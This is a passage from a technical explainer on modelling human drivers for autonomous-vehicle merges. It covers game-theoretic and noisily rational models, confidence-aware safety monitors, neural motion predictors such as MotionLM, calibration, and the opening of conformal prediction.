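A human driver who yields loses one unit for the delay, whatever the ego vehicle does. A driver who goes loses nothing if the ego vehicle waits, but if it merges, both cars are in danger and both lose three units. Yielding therefore leaves the driver two units better off than going if the ego vehicle merges, and one unit worse off if it waits.

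Predicting what the driver will do requires both these payoffs and an assumption about how each driver anticipates the other's choice.

In a Stackelberg game, one driver leads by committing to a plan, and the other sees the plan and chooses the best response. Suppose the ego vehicle leads. The human driver would yield if it merged and go if it waited, so the ego vehicle gets 1 from merging and 0 from waiting. It therefore merges, and the driver yields. If the human driver leads instead, the ego vehicle would merge if the driver yielded and wait if the driver went. The driver gets −1 from yielding and 0 from going, so the driver goes and the ego vehicle waits.

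The prediction thus depends on who leads, which the ego vehicle can't observe directly. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier game-theoretic planners assumed that the human always follows. With the payoffs above, such a planner always predicts that the driver will make way.

Level-k reasoning doesn't require either driver to see the other's plan. A level-0 driver ignores the other car, a level-1 driver chooses the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver chooses the best response to a level-1 driver, and so on. Suppose the ego vehicle's lane is ending, and at level 0 the ego vehicle merges and the human driver keeps going. A level-1 human driver assumes that the ego vehicle will merge regardless, and yields. A level-1 ego vehicle assumes that the human will keep going regardless, and waits. A level-2 human driver assumes that the ego vehicle will wait, and keeps going, while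 a level-3 human driver yields again.

The assumption about level-0 behavior matters as much as the driver's level. For example, if a level-0 ego vehicle waits at the end of the ramp, a human driver at any level proceeds.

### Noisily rational drivers

Both structures predict a definite action, whereas real drivers with the same preferences don't always act the same way. A noisily rational model allows for this:

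chance of an action = exp(β × its value) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the driver favours the better action. With only two actions, if yielding is worth D units more than going, the formula becomes

chance of going = 1 / (1 + exp(βD))

When the ego vehicle merges, D is 2. At β = 1 the chance that the driver goes is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 percent. At β = 3 it is 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25 percent. At β = 0 the driver ignores the payoffs and goes half the time. Only the product of β and D matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. An engineer can therefore learn little from a value of β without knowing the payoffs.

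In a working system, the payoffs come from data. Tian and colleagues model a driver's reward as a weighted sum of terms for reaching the speed limit, driving smoothly, staying near a reference path such as the lane centre, making progress and avoiding collisions. They set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for weights that give recorded drivers' choices a high reward. Each action is a whole trajectory over the next two seconds. There are infinitely many, so the computer generates a limited set of plausible acceleration and steering profiles and applies the formula to that set.

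In a quantal response equilibrium, both drivers choose with this noise, and each takes into account how often the other chooses each action. The solution is a pair of probabilities that are consistent with each other. With the payoffs above and β = 1 for both, the human driver goes about 60 percent of the time and the ego vehicle merges about 20 percent of the time.

These figures are easy to check. If the ego vehicle merges 20 percent of the time, going is worth 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6 to the human driver, compared with −1 for yielding. With this advantage of 0.4, the formula gives a 60 percent chance of going. If the human goes 60 percent of the time, merging is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 to the ego vehicle, compared with 0 for waiting, and the formula gives a 20 percent chance of merging.

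| Structure | Prediction for the human driver |
|---|---|
| Stackelberg, ego vehicle leads | Yields |
| Stackelberg, human leads | Goes |
| Level-1 driver | Yields |
| Level-2 driver | Goes |
| Quantal response equilibrium, β = 1 | Goes with probability 0.6 |

Seeing one driver yield does little to identify the right game structure, because a Stackelberg follower and a level-1 driver would both have yielded. An engineer would need to observe drivers in situations where the structures predict different actions.

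### From probabilities to a collision bound

Suppose a collision can happen only if the ego vehicle merges and the human driver goes. The risk of merging is then at most the probability that the driver goes. If the safety threshold (δ) is 1 percent, the planner accepts the merge at β = 3, where the driver goes with probability 0.25 percent, and rejects it at β = 1, where the probability is 12 percent.

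A real merge takes several seconds, during which the driver can change their mind. The planner can divide this time into steps and bound the total risk by adding up the risk at each step, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Four steps with a risk of 0.25 percent each have a total risk of at most 1 percent, even if the steps are not independent.

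*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that assumes the human driver either brakes or keeps going at each step, so the possible futures form a branching tree. A learned formula gives the probability of each decision from the positions and speeds of both cars, and a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) turns the decision into motion. The planner limits the total probability of the branches in which the cars come too close.

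The learned probabilities contain errors because the training data are limited. Börve and colleagues therefore consider every probability distribution within a certain relative entropy of the learned one. Relative entropy measures how poorly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. The plan must satisfy the limit for the worst distribution in this set. The set shrinks as data are added.

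Börve and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated road crossing, with both cars starting 15 metres from the intersection at 20 km/h and a 10 percent limit on the risk of coming too close. A planner that guarded against every possible human decision crossed before the human in only 1.7 percent of cases. With 1,000 training examples, the new planner crossed first in about half of cases and almost never violated the distance limit. With a billion examples, it crossed first in 56 percent and violated the distance limit in 1.2 percent. A planner given the true probabilities crossed first in 59 percent and violated the distance limit in 2.9 percent. Even with a billion examples, the new planner was more cautious than necessary, which Börve and colleagues suggest may be because their error bounds are too loose.

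The simulation was favourable in this respect because the human's decisions came from the same type of formula that the planner was learning, and the planner had an exact model of how the human would brake or drive on. The guarantee requires this kind of match, since it assumes that the set of formulas under consideration includes the true one.

The same is true of the simple merge. If β is 3 but the driver is in a hurry, so that yielding is worth only 0.5 units more than going, the real chance of going is 18 percent instead of 0.25 percent. If the payoffs are right but the driver assumes that the ego vehicle will wait, going is worth 1 unit more than yielding, and the chance of going is 95 percent. In both cases the planner calculates a risk below 1 percent and merges.

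### Bayesian updating with a wrong model

A planner can adjust the parameters of its driver model as it observes a driver. Bayesian updating starts with a weight on each candidate setting of the parameters. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the candidate setting, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If one candidate is correct and the observations can distinguish it from the others, its weight approaches one.

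If none is correct, the weights usually still converge. They settle on the candidate with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which is the sum, over all possible actions, of

p × ln(p/q)

where p is the real probability of the action and q is the candidate's.

Suppose a driver goes in 2 percent of the moments when the model favours yielding by 2 units, and the only candidates are β = 1 and β = 3. The relative entropy is 0.069 for β = 1, which predicts going in 12 percent of moments, and 0.024 for β = 3, which predicts 0.25 percent. The weight therefore shifts to β = 3, and after 200 moments, including four in which the driver went, the odds in its favour are more than 7,000 to 1. The planner then assigns almost all its probability to a setting that underestimates the risk by a factor of eight. If it merges whenever the predicted risk is below 1 percent, it will merge in these moments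 even though the true risk is 2 percent.

The weights measure only how well each candidate fits relative to the others. A candidate with a weight close to one fits much better than the rest but may still fit badly.

Adding a candidate near β = 1.9, which predicts a 2 percent chance of going, would solve this problem. But no value of β fits a driver who looks at a phone 12 percent of the time, for long stretches, and always goes while doing so but otherwise always yields. At β = 1 the model matches this driver's average almost perfectly, so updating settles on that value. But the model treats each moment as a separate random choice, so it gives five consecutive moments of going a probability of about one in 40,000. The actual probability is close to 12 percent if each stretch on the phone lasts much longer than five moments.

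Brown and colleagues describe a related weakness of estimators that update a previous estimate with each new observation. These estimators can use information from far in the past, but they may be slow to discard it when a driver suddenly changes intention. An estimator that uses only the last few observations adapts more quickly but is more sensitive to noise.

### Treating β as confidence in the model

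*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes instead to treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behaviour, since a person who does something improbable may be behaving sensibly for reasons the model leaves out. β is updated continually, rising when the predictions are good, which makes them more precise, and falling when they fail, which spreads them over more of the possible actions.

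Suppose the planner in the merge gives equal weight to β = 3 and β = 0.1, and the driver unexpectedly goes. The probability of going was about 0.25 percent at β = 3 and about 45 percent at β = 0.1, so this one observation raises the weight on β = 0.1 from 50 to 99.5 percent. The planner now predicts about a 45 percent chance that the driver will go again, while a planner with β fixed at 3 would still predict 0.25 percent.

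Some of this difference comes from the starting weights. With equal weights, the planner predicts a 23 percent chance that the driver will go before it has observed anything, which is too high to allow a merge. A planner that starts with 99 percent of the weight on β = 3 predicts 0.7 percent. After one unexpected "go", its prediction rises to 29 percent, so a single observation can change the prediction sharply even when the starting weights heavily favor one value of β.

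Confidence returns more slowly. In the equal-weight example, the driver has to yield nine times after the first update before β = 3 regains half the weight. Fisac and colleagues reduce the influence of old observations by letting the weights drift back towards equality over time. They also find that about ten candidate values of β are enough to improve on a fixed value, which keeps the calculation fast. Researchers are still working on speed, as in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

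They recorded 48 paths from 16 people walking in a room, then simulated a small drone flying through the same space while the recordings played. They compared the updated β with two fixed values, 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the model included, all three versions were about equally safe and efficient.

In another setup, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. With the updated β, the drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than with either fixed value. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one with the updated β arrived several seconds sooner.

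These results support the method, but they are only indirect evidence that it would work in traffic. The model assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone, and the recorded walkers could not react to it. Fisac and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a light drone that stays out of people's way. Like the similar assumption in Lindemann and colleagues' planner, it does not suit a merge, where drivers react to each other.

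The drone's collision threshold of 1 percent is also less strict than it seems, because the planner applies it to the highest risk at any single moment rather than to the total risk over the flight. If the risk is 0.8 percent at each of three moments, the planner accepts the path, although the total risk could be as high as 2.4 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on the drone's ability to change its plan as the predictions change. A car that has already moved into a lane in front of another has fewer ways to change its plan.

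*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the safety analysis by relating the method to reachable sets, and demonstrates the method with a real drone flying near a pedestrian. The paper describes the resulting paths as, "to a good approximation", collision-free with a chosen high probability.

### Confidence in a game between drivers

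Tian and colleagues apply the same idea to drivers who respond to each other. Their system models a driver as either the leader or the follower in a Stackelberg game. It pairs each role with three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20) and updates the weights on all six combinations together. If neither role explains the driver's behaviour, most of the weight moves to the lowest β.

The predictions go to a safety monitor, which overrides the planner when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable. A standard monitor guards against every control the human driver could physically apply. This monitor excludes trajectories whose predicted probability is below 0.001, then guards against the full range of acceleration and steering found in the remaining trajectories. If the driver is clearly following, trajectories in which they speed up to block the ego vehicle are excluded, and the monitor intervenes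 less. When β is low, all trajectories become about equally likely, few are excluded, and the monitor becomes almost as cautious as the standard one.

The simulations covered merges into a roundabout and lane changes on a highway, with 20 interactions for each type of human driver. One type played the Stackelberg game well and another played it imperfectly. The third, a distracted driver, ignored the ego vehicle and kept its controls constant. The table gives the override rate, which is how often the monitor took control.

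| Scenario | Simulated driver | Standard monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout | Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway | Plays the game well | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway | Plays it imperfectly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No collisions occurred with either monitor. The confidence-aware monitor intervened much less often than the standard one when the driver fitted the model, and nearly as often when the driver was distracted.

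Tian and colleagues then removed parts of the system to test which ones mattered. Without the inference of β, the monitor kept relying on the game even when the driver was distracted, and the collision rate in the roundabout rose from zero to 25 percent. When they kept the inference but replaced the game with a model of a driver who ignores other cars, no collisions occurred, but the override rate was 24.7, about the same as with the standard monitor. This model always fit poorly when drivers were responding to the ego vehicle, so confidence in it stayed low. Inferring β prevents collisions when the driver model is wrong, but the ego vehicle still needs a model that is often accurate to drive efficiently.

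This is good evidence that the mechanism works as intended, but weaker evidence about safety on the road, because the cooperative simulated drivers followed the same game the monitor used to predict them. Also, with no collisions in only twenty interactions, the collision rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the ego vehicle. The confidence-aware monitor classified fewer of these interactions as unsafe than the standard monitor did, but it still classified some as unsafe, so it remained more cautious than the human drivers. The recordings came from the dataset they had used to set the reward weights, so the model may have fit better than it would on other data.

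### Adding confidence to a neural network

The method also works without a payoff table. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts how road users will steer and accelerate. The paper divides the variance of the network's Gaussian output by β. A β of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, while the lowest value used, 0.03, makes the standard deviation almost six times as large. The ego vehicle then calculates where the other car could go within the wider range of controls and avoids that area.

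They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded traffic, with a simulated ego vehicle approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. In the first, a stationary car in the rightmost lane began a U-turn, although the network had predicted that it would stay put or creep forward. With the original predictions, the ego vehicle detected the danger 5 metres before the stop line, braked as hard as it could and still hit the car. With the confidence update, it detected the danger 47 metres before the line and stopped, decelerating at 4.7 m/s².

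In the second scene, a driver passed a stop sign while the cars around them stayed where they were. The network takes nearby cars into account and predicted that this one would stay too. The ego vehicle detected the danger 37 metres before the stop line with the confidence update and 6 metres before it without the update. Without the update, it stopped 16 metres past the line and collided.

These gains are large, but Nakamura and Bansal chose two scenes in which the network failed, so the results can't show how often the wider predictions would make the ego vehicle brake for a car that wouldn't have crossed its path.

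### Errors that a lower β cannot correct

The method can help only after a driver has behaved surprisingly. Until the merge starts, a driver looking at a phone follows the car ahead just as an attentive driver would. Suppose the planner starts with equal weights on β = 3 and β = 0.1, then observes the driver keeping a normal distance nine times, an action that scores 2 units higher in the model than the alternative. The weight on β = 3 rises to 99.5 percent, and the predicted chance that the driver will go falls to about 0.5 percent. This is below a threshold of 1 percent, so the ego vehicle merges.

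The first unexpected "go" raises the prediction to about 21 percent, but by then the ego vehicle may already be partly in the lane. The same thing happened on a small scale in Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, where confidence in the network rose while the other car stood still, as predicted, and fell sharply once the car began to turn.

A planner could avoid becoming so confident by always keeping some weight on the low value of β. But if it keeps even 2.5 percent on β = 0.1, the predicted chance that the other driver goes never falls below about 1.4 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the ego vehicle would never merge in front of anyone. The designer has to choose between failing to detect some inattentive drivers and waiting for many attentive ones.

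Lowering β also cannot reverse a prediction. Given two possible actions, the model never assigns more than a 50 percent chance to the one it rates lower, yet the driver on the phone is almost certain to go. A planner with a strict risk limit will stop in either case, so the error may not matter if there is still time to stop. The error matters more for a planner that weighs the harm of a crash against that of a delay, because it would underestimate the chance of a crash by half.

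A different problem arises when the model omits one of the driver's goals. Suppose the human driver wants to take an exit just beyond the ramp, but the model has no payoff for exits. The driver slows down and moves to the right, which the model's payoffs don't account for, so β falls and the predictions spread out. The ego vehicle then becomes cautious about all the nearby road, including the space the driver is about to leave. A drone in a room may lose only a few seconds by waiting, but a car on a ramp can reach the end of the ramp before it merges.

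Fisac and colleagues show that a planner can infer a person's goal and β together, choosing among several known destinations while allowing that none of them may be right. If the exit is one of those destinations, the planner can recognise that the driver intends to take it and use the gap. If it is not, a low β can indicate that the model is missing something, but an engineer still has to identify it and add it.

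## How neural sequence models predict traffic

A neural sequence model learns from recordings which movements tend to follow which situations, so it doesn't need a list of drivers' goals. If enough recorded drivers slowed before an exit, the model can predict the slowing even if no one has defined a payoff for taking the exit.

### From recorded tracks to possible futures

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes a Waymo model that predicts each road user's next small movement from everyone's movements so far, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far.

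In the merge, the input would be the recent tracks of the ego vehicle, the human driver and the cars around them, together with the shape of the road and the state of any traffic lights. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns each item into a list of numbers. It then applies attention, which updates each item with information from the others. For each item, the network scores how relevant the others are, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix in the others' numbers. Engineers don't set the weights; the network learns how to calculate them during training. The weight between the human driver and the ego vehicle might then be large when their paths converge and small when a barrier separates them.

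The second half, the decoder, generates each road user's future motion in half-second steps. At each step it picks one of 169 motion tokens for each road user, from a grid with 13 options in each of two directions. A token describes a change in movement. The zero token repeats the previous step's displacement, so a car at a steady speed needs only that one. To pick a token, the decoder scores all of them and turns the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula as the noisily rational model, but the scores come from the network instead of from payoffs. It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities.

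At each step, the model samples a movement for every road user at the same time. Before the next step, it uses attention to take account of how the others have just moved. If the ego vehicle edges left in one step, the model can make another driver more likely to brake in the next. Seff and colleagues justify this one-step delay by noting that an unimpaired driver generally needs at least half a second to release the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

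Sixteen draws per road user give one possible eight-second future, or rollout. The computer generates up to 512 rollouts with each of eight separately trained copies of the network, then groups them all into six futures and assigns each a probability. If the driver yields in about 70 percent of the rollouts, the probabilities of the futures in which the driver yields should add up to about 0.7.

Other predictors output whole paths at once. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes several, including Wayformer, that produce 64 weighted candidate paths and then reduce them to five or six. Many such predictors predict each road user's path separately, so the most likely paths for the driver and the ego vehicle may run through the same spot at the same moment.

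### What training rewards

MotionLM trains on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 1.1 million examples with one second of history and eight seconds of recorded future. The computer converts each recorded future into tokens and adjusts the network's parameters to make those tokens as probable as possible. In practice it minimises

loss = −(sum of ln(probability) over the recorded tokens)

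Suppose that 70 percent of drivers yield and 30 percent go in situations where the network receives the same input. If the network gives yielding a probability of 0.7, its average loss is 0.61. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.76, because the higher probability raises the loss from drivers who go by more than it lowers the loss from drivers who yield. Training therefore favors probabilities that match how often drivers yield or go, not safety or an understanding of why they yield.

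### From Social LSTM to MotionLM

Social LSTM (2016) predicted pedestrians' movements using a recurrent network for each person and a pooling layer that shared information between neighbours. Deo and Trivedi adapted the idea to highway traffic by preserving the neighbouring cars' positions relative to each other (recounted in *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Trajectron++ (2020) added hidden variables that can take different values for different manoeuvres. Nakamura and Bansal later combined this network with a confidence estimate. Wayformer (2022) replaced recurrence with attention, and MotionLM reused its encoder design.

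On Waymo's test for single road users, all six of Wayformer's predicted paths missed the real one in 12.3 percent of cases, compared with 10.6 percent for MotionLM. Predicting two interacting road users together is much harder. MotionLM ranked first on the test for interacting pairs when it came out, but in 41 percent of cases none of its six joint predictions was close enough to what the pair did.

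### More data and larger networks

Waymo has since measured how much predictions improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 MotionLM-type networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network took five seconds of history as input and predicted the motion of eight road users over the next eleven seconds.

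The loss fell steadily as the amount of computation grew. To make the best use of that computation, the number of parameters should grow with its 0.63 power and the number of training examples with its 0.44 power, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were around 50 times smaller than a language model trained with the same computation, which helps on a vehicle, where predictions have to be fast. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the networks are smaller partly because uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the recordings, so a network needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

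A formula in which the loss levels off above zero also fitted the results much better than one in which it keeps falling towards zero. The remaining loss might reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues think the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and basic inputs are more likely causes.

Baniodeh and colleagues also adapted the networks to drive a simulated ego vehicle. Failures, defined as collisions or progress much faster or slower than the human driver's, became rarer with scale. This supports scaling as a way to make the networks drive more like a person, but because the count combines both kinds of failure, it does not show how much the collision rate fell. They consider the range of computation across the networks, little more than a hundredfold, too narrow to establish a law for these driving measures.

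More recent systems build on the same designs. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reports results on the 2025 version of Waymo's interactive test, which still requires predicting the joint future of two road users. *VL-DPO* (2026) trains a MotionLM-style network on eight road users, with twelve predictions for each. It then fine-tunes the network for the ego vehicle alone, using preferences from a vision-language model, which processes images and text.

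*DriveWAM* (2026) starts from a foundation model, a large network already trained on general video. Its average error over four seconds was 1.01 metres with 4,000 driving clips and 0.83 metres with 100,000. Without the video training, the error was 1.10 metres. These errors are for the ego vehicle's path, so they show that general video helps a network learn to drive, but they don't measure how well it would predict other drivers.

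A predictor trained on one large dataset may not work elsewhere. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) studied 24 datasets in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* and reported that networks trained on one often fail to generalise because road layouts, behaviour and sensors differ.

### Yielding without a rule

Unlike the IDM, MotionLM doesn't need someone to decide which car is the leader before it can predict a merge. It also predicts interactions for which no engineer wrote a rule. In one of Seff and colleagues' examples, a car makes room for another that is changing lanes, at a time that depends on when the lane change happens. In another, a turning car most probably waits for a cyclist but may turn before the cyclist arrives. In a third, the network predicts that a pedestrian will wait when it accounts for a turning car's path, although it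 predicts that she will cross when it models her alone.

Part of the effect comes from the model's attention between road users during the rollout. When Seff and colleagues removed this attention, the predicted paths of different road users overlapped 38 percent more often. In some predictions, cars hit pedestrians while turning or failed to give way.

However, a network can predict realistic yielding without having learned how drivers respond to each other. Srinivasan and colleagues examined three predictors on recordings from two American highways. All three reproduced almost perfectly the tendency of the car that is closer in time to the merging point to pass it first. One of them predicts each car independently of its neighbours, so speeds and distances were enough to reproduce this particular behaviour.

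### What a low average error hides

Suppose a new version of a predictor is 0.1 metres more accurate in 99 cases out of 100 and 9 metres less accurate in the other. Its average distance error falls, even though the case it predicts worse could be one where a driver fails to brake.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors fall into a group of small errors and a group of large ones. The share of large errors ranged from 5.9 to 42.3 percent, depending on the predictor and the dataset.

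Srinivasan and colleagues compared three predictors. The one with the lowest average error was off by 4.5 metres after five seconds, compared with 5.6 and 6.2 metres for the others, and it also predicted the fewest lane changes by highway drivers near a merging car. On one of the highways, real drivers changed lanes more often when they and a merging car were due to arrive at about the same time, and none of the predictors reproduced this. The evidence for this failure is thin because the pattern in the human data was significant in only one of several comparisons, and the analysis used only each predictor's most probable path, which would leave out a lane change with a probability of 40 percent. There is clearer evidence that the predictors had difficulty keeping cars apart, since their paths came within 0.3 metres of other cars more often than real drivers did.

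Likelihood has a similar weakness. If a driver does something dangerous once in 10,000 cases and the network predicts once in 100,000, it underestimates the risk tenfold, but its average loss rises by only 0.00014. Predicting a yield with a probability of 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.7 raises the loss about a thousand times as much. Training therefore lowers the loss far more by correcting predictions of common choices than of rare ones, although the rare ones determine whether a planner meets a strict safety threshold (δ).

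### When probabilities do not match frequencies

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20 percent happen about 20 percent of the time. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* notes that researchers have paid far less attention to calibration than to estimating uncertainty. A common accuracy measure ignores calibration because it scores only the candidate path closest to the real one, regardless of whether the predictor gave that path a probability of 1 percent or 90 percent.

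The way engineers train predictors with 64 candidate paths makes this worse. Adjusting all the candidates towards every recorded path tends to make them nearly identical, so engineers use winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the candidate closest to the recorded path. Wu and colleagues show that this works like k-means, a method that divides data into clusters around their averages. The resulting candidates cover a wide range of futures, but a single manoeuvre is split among many of them.

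Suppose 50 of the 64 candidate paths are slightly different ways of yielding and the other 14 are ways of going. If the driver yields with probability 0.7, each yielding path gets a probability of about 0.014 and each going path gets about 0.021. A planner that keeps the six most probable paths will keep only paths on which the driver goes, although the driver is more than twice as likely to yield. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by merging similar paths and adding up their weights, or by letting neighbouring candidates share the credit for each recorded path. Neither method requires training a new predictor.

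Calibration can also look good on average but be poor at the low predicted risks a planner relies on. *CoSel* (2026) tested a predictor in simulated towns by sending imaginary vehicles at constant speeds through recorded traffic. With detections from the ego vehicle and roadside sensors, paths with a predicted collision risk of 65 percent led to contact 46 percent of the time, so the predictor overestimated the risk. But with the ego vehicle's detections alone, 7.1 percent of paths with a predicted risk of zero led to contact. Adding roadside sensors cut this to 2.9 percent, which suggests that many of the missed collisions involved road users the vehicle had not detected. A planner with a risk threshold of 1 percent would have accepted all the paths with a predicted risk of zero, including those that led to contact.

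### Calibrating Gaussian predictors

Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tried to correct calibration during training. They worked with predictors that output a Gaussian for each future position of a pedestrian. Apart from a constant, the usual likelihood loss for one position is

loss = ln(area of the predicted spread) + d²/2

where d is the distance from the predicted centre to the true position, in units of the predicted spread. A narrow spread lowers the first term and a wide one lowers the second. With unlimited data the two should balance at the right width, but Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues argue that in practice training can lean too far either way. A network that has partly memorised its training data, for example, makes smaller errors there than on new cases, and so learns a spread that is too narrow.

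If the Gaussian is right, 39 percent of true positions have a d below 1, 86 percent below 2 and 99 percent below 3. The new loss penalises departures from this pattern and adds a separate penalty for errors in the predicted centre. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues tested it on ETH and UCY, two public collections of pedestrian recordings that together cover four scenes. The predictors used 3.2 seconds of recorded motion to predict the next 4.8. The table shows the results for Social LSTM, averaged over the scenes.

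| Region around the prediction | Should contain | Contains, usual loss | Contains, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| d below 1 | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| d below 2 | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| d below 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |

The new loss brings every region closer to its target, but pedestrians still left the largest region 6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The inner region is too wide and the outer one is too narrow, which suggests that extreme errors are more common than in a Gaussian, a problem that adjusting the Gaussian's width cannot fix.

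Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then simulated a robot crossing the recorded crowds, using four predictors in each of the four scenes. The robot reached its goal more often with the new loss in ten of the sixteen comparisons and less often in five, with one tie. Its average success rate rose from 83 to 86 percent. The largest reduction in collisions was from 29 to 15 percent of runs. Each scene had only 44 to 108 runs, so some of the smaller differences amount to one or two crossings. The robot still collided in 7 to 21 percent of runs, partly because the planner accepted a collision probability of up to 20 percent and recorded pedestrians cannot step aside.

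The robot also took longer in thirteen of the sixteen comparisons, by about a tenth on average over all sixteen, because wider regions made it wait or take detours. In the most extreme case, the new loss raised a predictor's average error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet the robot's success rate rose from 80 to 91 percent and its travel time doubled. The predictor's uncertainty estimates matched its actual errors better, so the robot kept its distance.

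The improvement did not carry over fully to new places. For the most recent predictor, the average gap between nominal and actual coverage was 5.6 percentage points when it was trained and run in the same scene, and 15.2 when it was trained on the other three scenes. Conformal prediction also depends on data that resemble the new scene.

### Errors that grow over a rollout

During training, MotionLM predicts each token from the real tokens before it. On the road, it has to use its own earlier predictions instead, so a small error at one step becomes part of the input for the next.

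Suppose the network adds 0.05 m/s too much to a car's speed at every half-second step. The predicted position is wrong by less than 8 centimetres after one second, but by 0.9 metres after four and 3.4 metres after eight. These figures assume that the error at each step stays the same. If the predicted car has drifted towards the edge of its lane, the next error may be larger, because few recorded drivers were in that position.

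Seff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say it does not prevent strong results in practice. They suspect coarse tokens help by hiding small differences in position. The ego vehicle also makes a new prediction from fresh measurements many times within eight seconds, so the errors cannot build up indefinitely. The errors still matter for a decision that depends on the later seconds of a prediction, such as whether a gap will be open when the ego vehicle reaches the end of the ramp.

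### Brake lights and other correlates

A network can predict an action accurately from a sign that accompanies it, without recognising its cause. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, give the example of a network that predicts braking only once the brake light is on. It would be right about most moments of braking in a recording, because the light stays on throughout. But the ego vehicle needs the prediction before the driver brakes, so the network would have to recognise the queue or the stop sign ahead.

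In one test, Sun and colleagues trained a recurrent network only on cars that left a roundabout by one exit. When other cars took different exits, the network sometimes predicted sharp turns towards the familiar one, even though its input included the route each car was following. Its average error rose from 0.53 to 2.96 metres, while the error of a model that plans from learned driving preferences rose from 0.72 to 0.80 metres. Sun and colleagues also trained five copies of the network, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal unfamiliar situations, but the copies often made the same wrong prediction.

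Relying on correlates is especially dangerous when a planner uses a network to predict how others will respond to its own plan. Seff and colleagues describe an ego vehicle waiting behind a stopped car. In recordings, when the car behind moves forward, the one in front has usually moved too. A network given the ego vehicle's whole plan in advance can therefore predict that the car in front will move if the ego vehicle does, and a planner might then drive into it. Giving MotionLM the whole plan is more dangerous, but it improved the accuracy score by 8.2 percent, against 3.7 percent when the model could use only the part of the plan that had already happened.

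MotionLM normally avoids this mistake by letting each movement depend only on earlier ones, but Seff and colleagues do not claim that it learns causes. For example, drivers often merge after another driver has flashed their headlights or waved them in, but the recorded tracks contain neither signal. The network could learn that drivers yield when someone pulls in, then predict that a driver will yield to the ego vehicle even when nobody has signaled it to merge.

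### Parameters without a meaning

RSS uses a single number for how hard the car ahead may brake, but no parameter in a network like MotionLM holds that value. An engineer could run the network on thousands of scenes and record the hardest braking it predicts, but the result would apply only to those scenes.

An engineer can read one limit directly from MotionLM's tokens, which cap how much a road user's movement can change in half a second. That cap has to be high enough to allow emergency braking and sharp swerves. The probability formula never gives any token a probability of zero, so every sequence of tokens remains possible, including one in which the driver accelerates into the ego vehicle. A worst-case planner that guarded against all of them would wait on the ramp, just as it would with a large reachable set. To merge, the planner has to treat some of these futures as too improbable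 to matter, so it depends on the network's probabilities being right.

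## Statistical guarantees for learned predictors, and the data they need

A planner that ignores some predicted futures as too improbable needs evidence that the network's probabilities are reliable. Conformal prediction uses the network's past errors instead of its probabilities, but its guarantee holds only if there is enough recorded traffic and new traffic resembles it.

### From 99 errors to one radius

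In the split version of the method, one part of the recordings trains the predictor and another part, the calibration set, measures its errors. Suppose the calibration set contains 99 merges, each from a different drive. For each merge, the engineer notes one error, the largest distance between the predicted and the real position at any moment of the prediction. After sorting the errors from smallest to largest, the engineer takes the one in position

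k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

where n is the number of calibration cases and δ is the safety threshold. With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so the 95th smallest error becomes the radius. If that error is 2.4 metres, the planner keeps the ego vehicle out of a tube with a radius of 2.4 metres around the next predicted path, after allowing for the size of the cars.

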